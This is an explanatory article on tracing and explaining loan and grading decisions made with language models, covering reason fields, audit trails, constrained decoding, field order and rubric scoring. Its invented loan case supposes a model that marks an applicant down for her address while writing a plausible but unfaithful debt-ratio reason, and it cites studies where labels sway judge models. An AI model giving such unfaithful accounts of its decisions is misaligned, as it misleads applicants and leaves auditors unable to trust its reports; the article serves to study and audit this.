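# Explaining and tracing decisions made with large language models: reason fields, event logs and audit trails

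## What it means to trace and explain an AI-assisted decision

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing. Banks, employers, schools and insurers now use these models to score loan applications, résumés, exam scripts and claims. The model produces a score, ranking or recommendation, which ordinary code or a staff member turns into a decision. The term "decision system" refers to this whole arrangement, including the model.

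Many decision systems store a short reason that the model writes for its score, partly because some laws require organisations to give reasons for their decisions. Someone who disputes a decision, or has to defend it, will probably read that reason first. Its usefulness depends on how the model generated it and on what kind of explanation the person wants.

### How a language model produces text

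A model reads and writes tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. To produce the next token, it converts all the text so far into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, whose constants (the model's parameters) training has fixed. The result is one number z for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software turns these numbers into probabilities:

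pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low T puts nearly all of the probability on the token with the largest z, and a high T spreads it more evenly. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. It repeats this until the model produces a token that marks the end or the output reaches a length limit.

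Suppose the text so far includes a loan application that lists a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, and the model has just written "The applicant's debt-to-income ratio is". The token "43" gets a very high probability because the figure appears earlier in the text. The same loop produces both a score and the reason for it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that when someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model writes a justification in terms of the subject matter. It does not print its activations, the intermediate numbers of the computation.

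Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, go further and claim that a model explaining its output has no access to the process that produced it. That absolute claim is probably too strong. In the usual design, the model computes each new token using intermediate results from earlier tokens, so some information about how a score arose could reach the explanation. But nothing in this process forces the model to report that information.

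### From application to refusal

A deployed system has many parts besides the model. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, sketch a bank's mortgage assistant. The bank's engineers further train an outside provider's model on customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. They write prompt templates, choose the generation settings, connect the model to a catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules, and add filters that block unsuitable content. Loan officers keep the formal authority to lend. Staff can change the template, the settings or the catalogue without changing the model, and any of these changes can affect what a customer reads.

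An invented loan case, with invented figures, shows how such parts fit together when the software scores applications:

1. The applicant sends in a form and supporting documents, and the software adds a credit report.
2. Code places these facts in a prompt template, next to the instructions, the scoring criteria and the lender's policy.
3. Code sends the finished prompt to a particular version of a model with particular generation settings. This is the model call.
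4. The model writes its output into named slots, which the system stores as the output record. Some slots hold scores for separate criteria. One of them, the reason field, holds the model's stated reason: a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, meaning that debt payments take up 43% of the applicant's income.
5. Code combines the scores into a weighted total of 62 and compares it with the lender's threshold of 65. The total falls short, so the code marks the application as declined.
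6. A loan officer reviews the result and can confirm or overturn it. Here the refusal stands.

Step 5 is easy to explain because it is arithmetic that anyone with the scores and the weights can check. Step 4 is harder, because it is unclear why the model wrote scores that add up to 62 when three more points would have secured the loan. The stated reason, a high debt ratio, is supposed to help explain this, but the sentence in the reason field doesn't show whether the debt ratio made the difference between approval and refusal or only lowered the total a little.

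According to the trade publication TechTarget, a person who makes the final decision may be working from the software's summary, score or shortlist rather than the raw material. If the loan officer in step 6 saw only "62, decline, debt-to-income ratio 43%", her confirmation adds little independent evidence that the refusal was sound. A record that shows she confirmed the refusal but omits what she saw makes the human check look stronger than it was.

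### Three questions in one word

Someone who asks for an explanation of a loan refusal may want to know its history, including which data went in, which model version ran, what came out and who confirmed it. Traceability makes it possible to answer. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes, defines traceability as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, system elements and tasks. Ojewale and colleagues define it in a way that is closer to the loan case, as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time.

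The history of a decision comes from an event log, a stored, time-ordered record of what the system and its users did. An audit trail is an event log that its keeper has protected and organised so that an outsider can reconstruct a given decision. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail does not explain what caused the decision.

Someone else may want to know whether the refusal was right under the rules. This is a question of justification, and answering it requires information from outside the model, namely the lender's policy, the true facts about the applicant and the officer's authority. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) uses the example of credit scoring to apply an older philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, which is how a conclusion came about, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning that supports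 it before others. Technical explanations of a model belong to the context of discovery, but Górski argues that a borrower needs the reasoning that justifies the decision.

An explanation can also be causal, identifying what about this prompt and this model produced the scores. Such an explanation would let someone say what the total would have been if the ratio had been lower or another line of the application had been different.

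Answering one of these questions well does not necessarily answer the others. In the loan case, a lender could keep a flawless audit trail, with every version number and time stamp. An outsider could use it to reconstruct the sequence of events and still not know whether the policy treats 43% as too high, or whether the ratio affected the scores. TechTarget notes that dashboards can show that software completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

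Now suppose the ratio does exceed the policy's ceiling, but the model marked the application down because of the applicant's address. Although the policy justifies the refusal, the lender has the wrong account of its cause, and applicants with the same ratio and better-regarded addresses may be getting loans.

Knowing the cause of a decision is not enough to justify or trace it either. One of Górski's examples is an explanation that an applicant aged 50 or younger would have got the credit. This may accurately describe how the model behaves, but it leaves open whether the lender is justified in holding age against a borrower, and it omits which version of the model ran and who approved the result.

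Górski concludes that justification is the better standard for consumers. The complaint behind this is fair, since a table of numerical weights does little for someone who has just been refused a mortgage. But the address example shows why justification alone is not enough. A lender with enough rules can often find one that fits a refusal after the fact, and a borrower can't learn from that rule whether something else caused the refusal.

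NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, divides the subject differently. It links transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability with "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. The "what" is close to traceability, and the "how" and "why" both touch on cause. None of the three covers whether the outcome was right under the rules, so a lender could report on all of them without checking the decision against its own policy.

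A decision record may also be false. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates four questions that people tend to confuse: whether a record has the required form, whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was a good one. Software can check the form, which is all that a well-formed sentence in a reason field establishes. A reader has to judge whether the answers are usable. Checking whether the record is true requires evidence from outside it, so a false record can pass every mechanical check.

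### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning process. The reason given in a reason field is faithful if it describes what influenced the model's output, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful.

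In the address version of the loan case, the stated reason is plausible but unfaithful. Lenders often give reasons like "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%", and a loan officer would find this one credible because the figure is in the file and bears on the ability to repay. But the ratio is not what lowered the score.

A model could learn to write such a sentence from explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a component that is trained on such explanations and then generates its own. Because it learns what people put in explanations, its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. A language model has presumably been trained on many accounts of why lenders turn people down, so a debt ratio is a likely continuation of "declined because", whatever produced the score.

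Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether a stated reason is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, however carefully they read it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. When people rate a reason, they are judging its plausibility. A reason can also be useful without being faithful. In the paper's thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

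Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for NIST, separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose the 43% includes a car loan that the applicant has already repaid. If the model did lower its scores because of the ratio, the stated reason is faithful even though the refusal rests on a wrong figure, and the applicant's best complaint is about the data. In the address version, the figure may be right, and correcting the file won't help.

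Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strict tests will find nearly every method unfaithful somewhere. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and kinds of input. In the loan case, the ratio might account for most of the shortfall or for one point of it, and the same sentence in a reason field could describe either.

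Not everyone agrees that an explanation must be faithful in this sense. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* argues that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that make the answer make sense, and that human beings can't observe their own brain mechanisms either. This seems right for a question about chemistry or grammar, where it hardly matters what went on inside the model if the reasons hold up. A loan refusal is different, because the applicant may accept that a high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse credit and still doubt that it was the reason in her case. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that explain human choices. Giving an account that tracks what actually shaped a choice is a larger achievement than writing a coherent one, and needs its own evidence.

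### Who asks what of the record

Phillips and colleagues note that the people who build a system, the regulators who oversee it and the people who use it want different things from an explanation. In the loan case, four people might open the same record with these questions:

| Person | Questions |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Is 43% correct, and which debts does it include? Did the ratio cost me the loan, or did something else? What would I have to change to get a yes? Whom can I ask to look again? |
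| Reviewer | Does our policy treat 43% as a ground for refusal? What is in the file that I cannot see on this screen? |
| Auditor | Which model version, prompt template and settings were live that day, and who approved them? What did the reviewer see, and did she change anything? Did other applicants with this ratio get the same result? |
| Engineer | What exact text went to the model, and what came back? Did the code compute 62 correctly from the scores? Which part of the input moved them? |

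A good audit trail would answer most of the auditor's questions and the first two of the engineer's. The reviewer needs the policy and the full file. The applicant's questions are the broadest, and they touch nearly all the functions of an explanation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists four: showing which inputs and procedures affected the outcome, why the standard is just, how to correct or appeal the result, and who approved it and supervises it. According to the paper, fulfilling one of these functions does not fulfill the others.

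The applicant is also the person most likely to act on the stated reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. In the loan case, an applicant who believes the sentence about her debts may spend a year paying them down and then apply again. She has a good chance of clearing 65 if the ratio was what held her score back, but if it was her address, she has spent the year fixing something that wasn't the cause.

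## How a model fills in a reason field

The lender's code has to extract the score and the stated reason from the model's output automatically, so the software makes the model write both in a fixed format. The format is usually JSON, a plain-text notation that names each piece of data. A separate document, called a schema, lists the permitted names and the kind of value each one takes.

### From schema to output

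Here is a simplified schema for the invented loan case. The model writes the total itself, whereas code calculates it from several scores in the full system.

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "score":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "score"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This output fits the schema:

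```
{"reason": "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%", "score": 62}
```

It comes about as follows:

1. The software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at any point. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for that company's Claude models, the service also adds its own instruction about the format to the prompt. The model therefore reads some text that the lender did not write.
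2. The grammar requires an opening brace, the name "reason", a colon and a quotation mark. The model has no real choice here.
3. Inside the quotation marks almost any token is allowed. The model writes "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" much as it would in free text, and ends the field by producing a closing quotation mark.
4. The grammar now requires a comma, the name "score" and another colon.
5. Only a number may follow. The model writes 62, and the text it is continuing already includes the reason.
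6. A closing brace completes the object, and the model produces its end marker.

### Masking and renormalising

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the required format. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the software updates its position in the grammar, works out which tokens are legal there, runs the model, masks the illegal tokens and samples from the rest. Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding can be faster than ordinary generation, partly because some software skips the model where the grammar allows only one continuation.

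Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule for a single step. Let P(s) be the model's ordinary probability for token s, given the prompt and everything written so far, and let V be the set of tokens that the grammar allows at step t. Then:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z_t if s is in V, and 0 otherwise

Z_t = the sum of P(s) over all tokens s in V

Suppose the model is about to write the score, and its probabilities before masking are 0.40 for "62", 0.24 for "58", 0.16 for "70", 0.15 for a quotation mark and 0.05 for the word "about" (these figures, like the case, are invented). The schema allows only an integer, so the mask removes the quotation mark and the word. The remaining probabilities add up to Z_t = 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. "62" is still five-thirds as likely as "58", and the mask adds no information about which number suits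 this applicant.

However, masking can change the odds between two complete outputs. The probability of a legal output is its ordinary probability divided by the product of every Z_t along its path, so an output gains more when masking removes more probability along that path.

### A guarantee of form

With the schema in force, the lender's code can usually expect a reason that is a string and a score that is an integer. Anthropic warns that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches the length limit. Its service also doesn't enforce numerical limits during decoding. Its programming libraries usually move "minimum" and "maximum" out of the schema and into the field's description as a hint, and in some cases check the finished answer against them. The model could therefore return a score of 430, and the lender would depend on that later check to catch it.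 Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced support for both limits in the company's service.

An interface can also accept a schema without enforcing all of it. Geng and colleagues ran six constrained decoding systems on about 10,000 real schemas. They counted how many schemas each system accepted and, separately, how many its output complied with. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The closed systems from OpenAI and Google handled comparatively few but were very reliable on the ones they accepted.

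The format mask does not check whether the reason is correct. "Debt-to-income ratio of 34%" and "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" are both valid strings. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of eight names, with the working in a "reason" field and the result in an "answer" field. With the format mask on, Llama3-8B produced readable JSON every time but gave the right answer only 1.8% of the time.

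A model has to fill in a compulsory reason field even when nothing in particular stands out in an application, so the record will contain a reason whether or not there was a clear one.

A lender might use the mask to restrict the field to a list of approved reasons. If the list has no entry for the applicant's address, a model that marked her down for her address must record a different reason. Blocking the words a model would otherwise use can also change its verdict. In a small trial with film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues told four small models to answer "Positive" or "Negative", then blocked both words and allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points.

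### Why the order of the fields matters

Each token depends only on the text before it. With the reason first, the probability of the whole output splits like this:

P(reason, score | prompt) = P(reason | prompt) × P(score | prompt, reason)

With the score first, it splits the other way:

P(score, reason | prompt) = P(score | prompt) × P(reason | prompt, score)

In the score-first version, the model has already written 62 when it begins its reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the score. The reason could still be faithful, since the model may correctly report what led to the score, but the wording has to fit a number that will not change. If sampling had happened to produce 70, the model would probably have written a more favourable sentence about the same application.

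Putting the reason first lets it affect the score. The words "Debt-to-income ratio of 43%" are part of the input when the model chooses the score's digits, and a different opening to the reason might have led to a different score. But the score also depends directly on the prompt, as P(score | prompt, reason) shows. The applicant's address can lower the score without appearing in the reason, and researchers have found that models leave such influences out. Some designs try to bring the stated reason closer to what influenced the score by making the model settle on its evidence before it scores anything.

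A written reason also doesn't guarantee that the answer after it will match. Nguyen and colleagues report a case in which a model correctly listed the last letters of four words as o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". If a model can miscopy four letters, a loan model can presumably write a balanced reason and then give a score that doesn't match it.

A model that writes a reasoning trace before its structured output may settle on a score in the trace, in which case the reason field comes after the judgement even when it is first in the schema. With Anthropic's models, a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, so the company's documentation recommends asking for a short explanation and leaving the reasoning in a separate part of the response. The stored reason may then be closer to a summary of the reasoning than to the reasoning itself.

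### Interfaces that change the order

Putting "reason" first in the schema does not always put it first in the output. Castillo (2024), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on reasoning problems with two fields, "reasoning" and "answer", and found that accuracy was more than ten points lower than with free text. The Python library caused the drop by sorting the fields alphabetically, so the model had to answer before it reasoned. The fields of all 100 randomly generated schemas came back in alphabetical order. Renaming "answer" to "solution" put the reasoning first and removed the drop.

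Sorting the fields alphabetically would have kept "reason" before "score" in the loan schema, but only by luck. If the score field had been called "decision", it would have been placed before "reason".

In November 2025 Google announced that the interface now keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models. The fix may not cover function calling, a related feature in which the model fills in the inputs of a piece of software. One user, raghav-malik-bst, says in the bug report *Gemini Function Calling does not respect response schema field ordering* that fields still arrive out of order there. OpenAI promises output in the order of the schema, according to documentation a developer quotes in the forum post *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*

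Anthropic also keeps the schema's order, except that it puts required fields before optional ones. If a developer lists "reason" above "score" but makes only "score" required, the model will write the score before the reason. Marking both fields as required avoids this.

The order of fields in a JSON object has no meaning, so a database can rearrange them when it stores the object. An auditor who wants to know whether the model wrote the reason before the score needs the raw text that the model returned.

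### Does the format make the answers worse?

A lender could reasonably worry that forcing a model to reason inside JSON makes it reason badly. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported lower accuracy on reasoning tasks when models had to follow a set format. According to Castillo, the models tested included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all now several generations old. Castillo also notes that the structured formats did better on classification tasks. Critics replied that the comparison was unfair because the two conditions differed in more than the mask that enforces the format.

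In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study that tried to isolate the mask's effect by keeping the prompt and the requested output format fixed and switching only the mask on and off. Ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters attempted the problems, and an eleventh, with 32 billion, only extracted answers from the other models' text. The tasks were school arithmetic, competition mathematics and the last-letter puzzle with either four or eight names.

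The table gives selected accuracy figures, in per cent, for the four-name puzzle. "Inside JSON" means the model reasoned in a "reason" field. "Free, then JSON" means it reasoned in ordinary text and used JSON only for the answer.

| Model | Inside JSON, no mask | Inside JSON, format mask | Free, then JSON, no mask | Free, then JSON, format mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 1.8 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
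| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 75.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 86.7 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 94.7 |

The mask alone harmed none of these models, and often it changed nothing. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent loss comes from differences in prompts and output formats. They also offer a proof that masking cannot lower the probability of the right final answer if the grammar allows that answer, because masking divides the probability by a product of numbers no greater than 1. The proof takes the reasoning before the answer as given. Where a constraint also restricts the reasoning, they say the effect could go either way.

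Some of the large gains are less impressive than they look because the scoring counted any output that did not match the requested format as wrong. This included correct JSON inside the code-block markers that chat models often add, which ordinary software would accept. On school arithmetic, Gemma2-9B's score rose from 0% to 86.7% with constraints on, but the share of its outputs that parsed also rose from 0.2% to 100%, so the model could evidently do the arithmetic without constraints.

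Putting the reasoning inside JSON still lowered accuracy for some models. Llama3-8B solved the puzzle more than half the time in free text but almost never in JSON. For Qwen3-8B the JSON version was slightly better, and on school arithmetic it came within a point of free reasoning once the constraints were on. So a lender can probably use the mask without worry, but should test whether its own model loses accuracy when it writes its reasoning in a JSON field.

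Another kind of constraint, which Nguyen and colleagues call a validity constraint, restricts the answer itself. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised Llama3-8B's result from 53.6% to 71.0% when it reasoned freely, the largest such gain in the study. A loan schema has little to gain from this, because limiting the score to between 0 and 100 rules out 430 but none of the totals a reviewer might dispute.

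Geng and colleagues also report that constrained decoding improved results, by up to 4%. Castillo, however, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.2% in free text and 86.2% with a strict schema on puzzles that involve tracking shuffled objects, even with the field order corrected. The prompts were not identical, so this result does not refute the finding of Nguyen and colleagues, but it shows that a developer can still lose accuracy in practice.

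All of these tasks have a right answer that a program can check, whereas a loan score has none, at least on the day the model writes it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their formats were simple. They also tested models that are small compared with the commercial systems a bank would probably use, and ran them with any built-in reasoning mode switched off.

### Experiments on order

Two small public experiments compared the two field orders, and their results conflict. In Castillo's *Structured outputs* (2024), GPT-4o answered a set of reasoning questions three times in each order. It got 46.7% right with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, roughly 35 to 58 and 23 to 45, but the difference was significant in a test that compared the two orders question by question. Castillo does not state the number of questions, though the percentages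 would fit 50.

*Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, an undated blog post, found no consistent effect. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each) classified the styles of paintings, and field order changed each model's score by less than two points. A harder task added a second step, in which the model used its classification to choose a string of a certain length. Putting the reasoning first raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 3.9% to 10.2% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 7.8% to 6.5%. The post gives no error bars or test-set size, and scores this low make an effect hard to detect.

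The results may not conflict. Castillo's questions need several steps of working, which the model can use only if it writes them down before the answer. Recognising a style of painting needs much less working. Scoring a loan application could resemble either task, depending on how much the prompt requires the model to weigh up.

A larger study is closer to the loan case because its models made judgements. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had thirteen models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the order changed which answer it preferred. The models wrote an explanation before the verdict in the main experiment and gave only the verdict in a follow-up.

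Most models became less consistent without the explanation. The effect varied more on the hard set, where all the answers to a question came from one model and were close in quality. There, Qwen3-30B became 52% less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3's consistency stayed the same or improved.

The follow-up removed the explanation instead of moving it to the end, but the effect on the verdict is nearly the same, because a model that explains itself afterwards has only the instruction to explain when it chooses. The study therefore gives lenders some reason to put the reason field first, especially with weaker models. However, it measures only how steady the verdicts are, so it would not detect a model that marked down the same addresses every time.

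Feng and colleagues also had models score answers one at a time, as a loan model scores applicants, and checked whether the higher-scored answer was the one the same model preferred when it compared the answers side by side. On the hard set, the two methods agreed between 20% and 42% of the time, depending on the model. Feng and colleagues suspect that models score against a poorly calibrated internal scale. A threshold of 65 is reliable only if the scale is steady enough to distinguish a 62 from a 65.

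## Building a score from separate criteria and cited evidence

In the full loan system, code calculates the total from the model's scores for separate criteria, called breakdown scores. Lenders added up points this way long before language models existed, and the older method is easier to explain.

### Scorecards and reason codes

An additive credit scorecard lists facts about an applicant, such as the number of recent late payments or years in the current job, divides the possible values of each into bands, and gives each band a fixed number of points. An analyst usually sets the points from records of past loans, so that bands with more defaults get fewer points. To score an applicant, code finds the applicant's band for each fact, adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off.

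Lenders can use the same points to explain a refusal. For each item, code subtracts the points the applicant earned from the maximum. It then sorts the items by points lost and prints a standard phrase for each of the largest losses, such as "too many recent late payments". Lenders can use these phrases, called reason codes, in the notices of refusal that credit law requires.

A reason code is calculated from the same numbers as the refusal, so it necessarily reflects how the scorecard reached the decision. Nobody can recompute the sentence in a reason field from the scores like this.

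### The loan case as a breakdown

In the invented loan case, the model scores four criteria from 0 to 100. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its breakdown score, the code computes:

total = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ

points lost on criterion i = wᵢ × (100 − sᵢ)

The last column of the table gives the breakdown score that would bring the total to 65 if the other three stayed the same. All the figures are invented.

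| Criterion | Weight | Breakdown score | Points earned | Points lost | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment capacity | 0.4 | 55 | 22 | 18 | 62.5 |
| Credit history | 0.3 | 70 | 21 | 9 | 80 |
| Income stability | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | 8 | 75 |
| Documentation | 0.1 | 70 | 7 | 3 | 100 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 62 | 38 | |

Repayment capacity and credit history lowered the total score the most, so they are the main reasons. Credit history scored higher than income stability but lowered the total more because it has more weight. Capacity would have to rise by 7.5 points to reach the threshold, or by 8 if the model writes only whole numbers.

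The stated reason, a debt-to-income ratio of 43%, presumably belongs under repayment capacity, the criterion on which the applicant lost the most points. But it leaves out credit history, where she lost three times as many points as she was short. She lost at least 3 points on every criterion, so a better score on any one of them could have secured the loan.

The order of the reasons also depends on the baseline the code compares the applicant with. Instead of the maximum, a lender could use the average scores of the people it approved. Suppose those averages are 60 for repayment capacity and 85 for credit history (also invented). The applicant then loses 0.4 × 5 = 2 points on capacity and 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 on history, so history becomes the main reason, although her file and scores are the same. A lender should therefore store the baseline with the reasons.

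The lender therefore knows exactly how the breakdown scores produce the total, and can ask whoever chose the weights to defend them. But the model still assigns each breakdown score from the documents. The arithmetic shows that a 55 for capacity took 18 points off the applicant's total, but not why the model wrote 55.

Many errors in that step can go unrecorded. Suppose the model took 3 points off every criterion because of the applicant's address. Without the deduction, her scores would have been 58, 73, 63 and 73, and her total exactly 65. Even with the deduction, the code would list capacity and history as the main reasons, and all the sums in the record would be correct.

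The figure of 7.5 points is likewise a fact about the code, and the applicant can't use it to work out how much debt to pay off. Clearing a debt might raise her capacity score by 2 points or by 20, and if the model reads the whole file at once, it could change her other scores too.

### How well models assign the scores

Research on automated marking gives some idea of how reliable the model's step is, because a marking rubric works much like a set of loan criteria. *ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) compiles 16,572 classroom answers in German to 112 science and mathematics questions. Experts marked each answer for how well it addressed the question and, outside mathematics, for its use of particular concepts and reasoning skills. Every level of every scale had a written definition.

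The researchers then gave the task to language models without any marked examples. They scored the results with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones and has a maximum of 100. On new questions, GPT-5-mini scored 43.3 for overall performance when its prompt contained only the names of the levels, and 64.0 when it also contained the descriptions. The descriptions also raised its score for the use of concepts from 42.6 to 59.8, but they lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score for reasoning skills from 34.4 to 25.5.

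A loan prompt that asks for "repayment capacity, 0 to 100" without describing the levels gives the model little guidance, and 7.5 points on such a scale have no clear meaning. Describing the levels should help, but GPT-5-mini was far from matching the experts even when it had descriptions. The experts did not always agree with each other, though Sun and colleagues report agreement among the experts using a different measure.

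A lender can also give the model less to judge. Code could place a ratio of 43% in a band, as a scorecard does, and the model would score only what someone has to read, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment. More of the total would then have an exact explanation.

### Whether the criteria are really separate

A breakdown is less informative if the same fact affects several scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark in which models mark answers against rubrics, requires each rubric item to test exactly one aspect and to be independent of the scores on other items. The loan criteria would probably fail this requirement, because an irregular income could lower the scores for both repayment capacity and income stability, and the applicant would lose points twice for one fact.

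Scores for separate qualities can also be correlated because of a halo effect, in which a general impression of a person or a text affects the mark for each quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in twelve models that marked essays. Good writers tend to do well on every trait, so raw correlations between the marks are weak evidence of halo, and the study reports a residual figure instead. At first, the models appeared to show about as much halo as the more halo-prone groups of human raters.

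The models showed less halo than the human raters when both scored two sets of essays on the same traits. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Models may well keep criteria apart better than people do, at least in essays, though not completely.

One possible remedy is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how this affects accuracy. Three inexpensive current models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) judged essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and exam answers from nine human-labeled datasets. Each model judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs one at a time, then judged the same texts against their whole rubrics in 1,021 requests.

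Three models and nine sets gave 27 comparisons. The two methods were level to within five percentage points in 16 of them, and 7 were inconclusive. Reading the whole rubric was clearly better in two and clearly worse in two. Both gains were on essays by language learners, where Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Only these gains remained statistically significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

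Even there, the improvement was uneven. Luna marked syntax more accurately with the whole rubric (30.6% against 13.2%) but cohesion less accurately (32.6% against 44.6%). The runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could also have contributed to the differences.

A lender therefore has little reason to prefer either method for its accuracy. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, depending on the model, even though they require five times as many requests. They also let the lender control what the model reads for each score. The call for repayment capacity, for example, doesn't need the applicant's address. If the lender leaves it out, the score can't depend on it directly, though the model might still guess the neighbourhood from something else, such as the name of a bank branch.

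The model may not need to write anything besides the scores. In the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and produce no free text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A lender using a decision model would have no reason field and would have to compute its reasons from the breakdown scores, as with a scorecard.

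### How labels move verdicts and explanations

A lender that keeps written reasons needs to know whether irrelevant information can affect them. To test this, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choose the better of two summaries of a document and explain the choice. They changed the labels but left the texts the same.

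The dataset held 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, a single language model had written both summaries in a pair as paraphrases, so neither had much of an advantage. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- **Blind:** The summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** The labels attributed candidate 1 to a language model and candidate 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. For the paraphrases this was only the standard assignment, since a language model had written both.
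- **Flip:** The labels were the other way round.
- **Placebo:** The summaries carried credible-looking badges that gave no useful information.
- **Reveal-After:** The model judged with flipped labels, then saw the correct ones and could revise its verdict.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each model chose candidate 1 when it gave a direct verdict with a brief explanation. No model declared a tie in these runs, although the prompt allowed ties.

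| Model | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the choices split almost evenly. Adding labels shifted the counts by hundreds, and even the meaningless badges had a large effect. When the correct labels replaced the flipped ones, the models changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts.

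The flipped-label results are hard to interpret because the paper's appendix and main text differ on which candidate the flipped label favours. All five models chose candidate 1 more often with flipped labels than without labels. The appendix treats this as a preference for the side that the misleading label favours. In the main text, the flipped label favours candidate 2, so the same counts show almost no movement towards the label. On either reading, the labels changed verdicts even though the texts stayed the same.

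The evidence about explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured how much the explanation changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, in cases where the verdict was the same with and without labels. They report values of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the models substantially rewrote their explanations. By the paper's formula, a value of 0.78 means that the numerical representations of the two explanations have a cosine similarity of −0.56. That would be strange for two short texts about the same summaries, so the size of the reported change is doubtful.

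Another test measured how often an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other label. The proportion was highest for Mistral-7B, at about 0.43, and no more than 0.10 for three of the models. Chance would give 0.5, so this is not strong evidence that the explanations reflected the labels.

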